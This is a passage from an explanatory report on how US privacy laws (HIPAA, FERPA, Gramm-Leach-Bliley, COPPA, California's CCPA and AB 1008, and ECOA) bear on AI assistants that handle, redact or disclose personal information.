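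Ordinary misses are also a serious problem under Safe Harbor, which makes no allowance for a filter that finds only most of the names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which a model trained on other clinical notes found 39% of the names, while simple tools with dictionaries of names found 97%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* cites a test in which language models removed about 99.2% of the protected information from 250 clinical letters. Even at that rate, if each letter had 20 identifiers and the misses were independent, about 15% of the letters would still contain at least one identifier (1 − 0.992²⁰).

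### Schools and universities

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), schools and universities that receive federal education funds usually need written consent to disclose personal information from a student's records. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or goes to college, and after that the student does. A school can share records without consent with staff who have a legitimate educational reason to see them, and with contractors under its direct control. An assistant can therefore show teachers their own pupils' marks, but usually not those of the whole school.

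Schools can also publish "directory information", such as names, phone numbers and awards, unless the family has opted out. An assistant therefore can't tell from the type of data alone whether a student's phone number is protected. It needs access to the list of families that have opted out.

Under FERPA, information is identifying if a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of what happened, could use it to identify the student with reasonable certainty. In a small school, "A tenth-grader who uses a wheelchair was suspended for fighting" could identify the student, although it contains none of the specific identifiers on HIPAA's list.

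Sometimes the law rules out redaction. If a school reasonably believes that the person asking for a record already knows whom it is about, the record counts as identifiable even without a name. Suppose a reporter asks why the football team's quarterback missed the final. Masking his name in the disciplinary report would not hide whose report it was, so the school has to withhold it unless it has consent or another exception applies.

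A school that releases de-identified data must also consider what it has released before. Combined releases are a particular risk with an assistant, which may answer many questions from the same person. Suppose it says that a class of 12 has an average mark of 71, and later that the 11 students without a scholarship average 70. The scholarship student's mark must then be 12 × 71 − 11 × 70 = 82, even though a detector would find no personal data in either answer.

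### Banks and lenders

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers banks and many other financial businesses, including mortgage lenders and tax preparers. It protects "nonpublic personal information", which can include the fact that someone is a customer. A bank's assistant that tells a stranger "I can't discuss her mortgage" may therefore have disclosed protected information. The assistant needs a neutral answer that doesn't confirm whether she is a customer, like the answer a clinic gives when asked whether someone is a patient.

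Before a bank shares this information with an unrelated company, it usually has to tell the customer and offer a chance to opt out. Exceptions cover processing the customer's transactions, preventing fraud and using contractors, such as the company that runs the bank's model. A bank can't give account numbers to unrelated companies for marketing, though it can give them encrypted numbers without the key.

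The financial privacy rules don't cover information that doesn't identify a customer, such as data with no names, addresses or account numbers. Masking those three things will often be enough in a table of payments, but probably not in a complaint from a borrower whose restaurant burned down last month, because the fire could identify the borrower.

The Act also makes it a crime to obtain a customer's information from a financial institution by deception. That may deter some impostors, but a model still can't verify who is typing. The FTC's security rules require lenders and other non-bank institutions to authenticate users and limit each user's access, so the assistant should check a customer's identity before it accesses the account.

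### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13 or that actually know they are collecting data from them. These services must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, according to a copy of the official notice at FR Tracker, so those changes are now in force.

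The amended COPPA rule's definition of personal information includes biometric and government-issued identifiers, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC shields kids' data online with COPPA rule refresh* (2025). Mondaq reports that companies also need separate parental consent to disclose children's data in ways that aren't integral to the service. In the FTC's view, giving the data to another company to train AI isn't integral. A company that offers a homework assistant therefore needs parents' separate consent to send children's questions to an outside developer for training.

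COPPA covers information collected from children, not information other people provide about them, so it doesn't apply when a father tells a chatbot about his daughter's asthma. But if a children's chatbot asks the girl for her full name and she answers, the company has collected personal information. Masking her name in the next reply doesn't change that, so the chatbot shouldn't ask for it without parental consent.

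Redacting public posts can keep a company within the law. A children's forum hasn't "collected" personal information from posts if it takes reasonable measures to delete virtually all of it before the posts appear, and also deletes it from its own records. The word "virtually" leaves some room for mistakes, which Safe Harbor does not.

A company that needs to find out which users are children may have to collect personal data to do so. According to Davis Polk, the FTC said in February 2026 that it would not enforce the consent requirement against companies that use children's data only to verify age, if they follow the rest of the rule. The FTC kept its existing guidance for schools because it expected the Department of Education to change the FERPA regulations.

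### California and AI systems

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over personal information held by larger businesses. It exempts health information protected by HIPAA and data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. In September 2024, the state passed AB 1008, under which personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". AB 1008 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

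California thus seems to have settled the question on which Hamburg's regulator and the EDPB disagreed, but the law's wording is ambiguous. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", meaning a model's parameters, whereas the final version refers to systems. A developer could argue that a system with a good output filter isn't "capable" of outputting someone's address, even if the model inside has memorised it. A regulator could answer that filters fail, or that the developer can remove them. The law also sets no threshold for how likely an output must be, and a system that produces a correct phone number once in a million attempts is in some sense capable of it.

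*Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), a memo for California's privacy agency, described the bill as underscoring existing law. Industry groups disagreed. CCIA (2024), in a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, called its wording inaccurate and misleading and objected that it didn't define AI systems. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray) also finds ambiguities in how the existing rights apply to language models.

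Deletion and correction work differently. Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. This right covers a user's chats and saved memories, and AB 1008 supports extending it to a model trained on those chats. It doesn't cover a page about the plumber Dana Whitfield that a developer copied from another website, because the developer didn't collect it from her. The CCPA's definition of personal information also excludes much of what is lawfully on the open web.

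The right to correction is wider because it covers any inaccurate personal information a business maintains about someone, whatever its source. A Californian in the same position as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, could argue that the system "maintains" the accusation because it can output it. The developer might reply that the model generated the accusation on the spot and never stored it. The same person would have more trouble removing a true but embarrassing newspaper story, because it is publicly available.

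Under the state's regulations, a business can meet a deletion request by erasing the information, de-identifying it or combining it with other people's data so that it no longer relates to an individual. An output filter does none of these things to the information in a model. If a person asks for a correction, the business can delete the disputed information instead, as long as that doesn't harm the person. Deleting a false accusation would be enough, but a doctor whose office is listed at the wrong address may need the right one to appear.

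### When the law requires an answer

HIPAA permits many disclosures but requires them only to patients who ask for their own information and to HHS when it investigates compliance. The patient's right matters most for an assistant. If a patient signs in to a hospital's assistant and asks for her record, refusing on privacy grounds would deny her a legal right, and so would masking her diagnosis. The hospital can withhold a few things, such as a therapist's separate session notes or information that a professional believes would endanger someone's life or physical safety.

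Other laws also oblige organisations to answer:

| Who asks | What they are entitled to | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | Their own medical record | 30 days |
| A parent or adult student | The student's education records | 45 days |
| A parent | Data that an online service collected from their child under 13 | None fixed |
| A rejected applicant for credit | The specific reasons | 30 days |
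| A Californian | The personal information that a business has collected about them | 45 days, extendable to 90 |

A new HIPAA rule will shorten the time limit for giving patients their medical records from 30 days to 15. HHS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Providers have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. Until then, an assistant that tells patients to expect their records within 30 days is still correct.

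The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not Gramm-Leach-Bliley, gives people the right to know why they were refused credit. A reason such as "You did not meet our internal standards" isn't specific enough. If a lender rejected someone because of a missed car payment, its assistant has to be able to tell that person so, even though a general filter for financial data might remove that detail.

All of these organisations can refuse a request until they have checked who is asking. Even then, they may have to redact some of the data. California's regulations forbid a business to disclose Social Security numbers, account numbers, passwords or fingerprint data when it answers a request for personal information, but the business must tell the person which of these it holds. For example, it must say that it has the person's Social Security number without giving the number itself.
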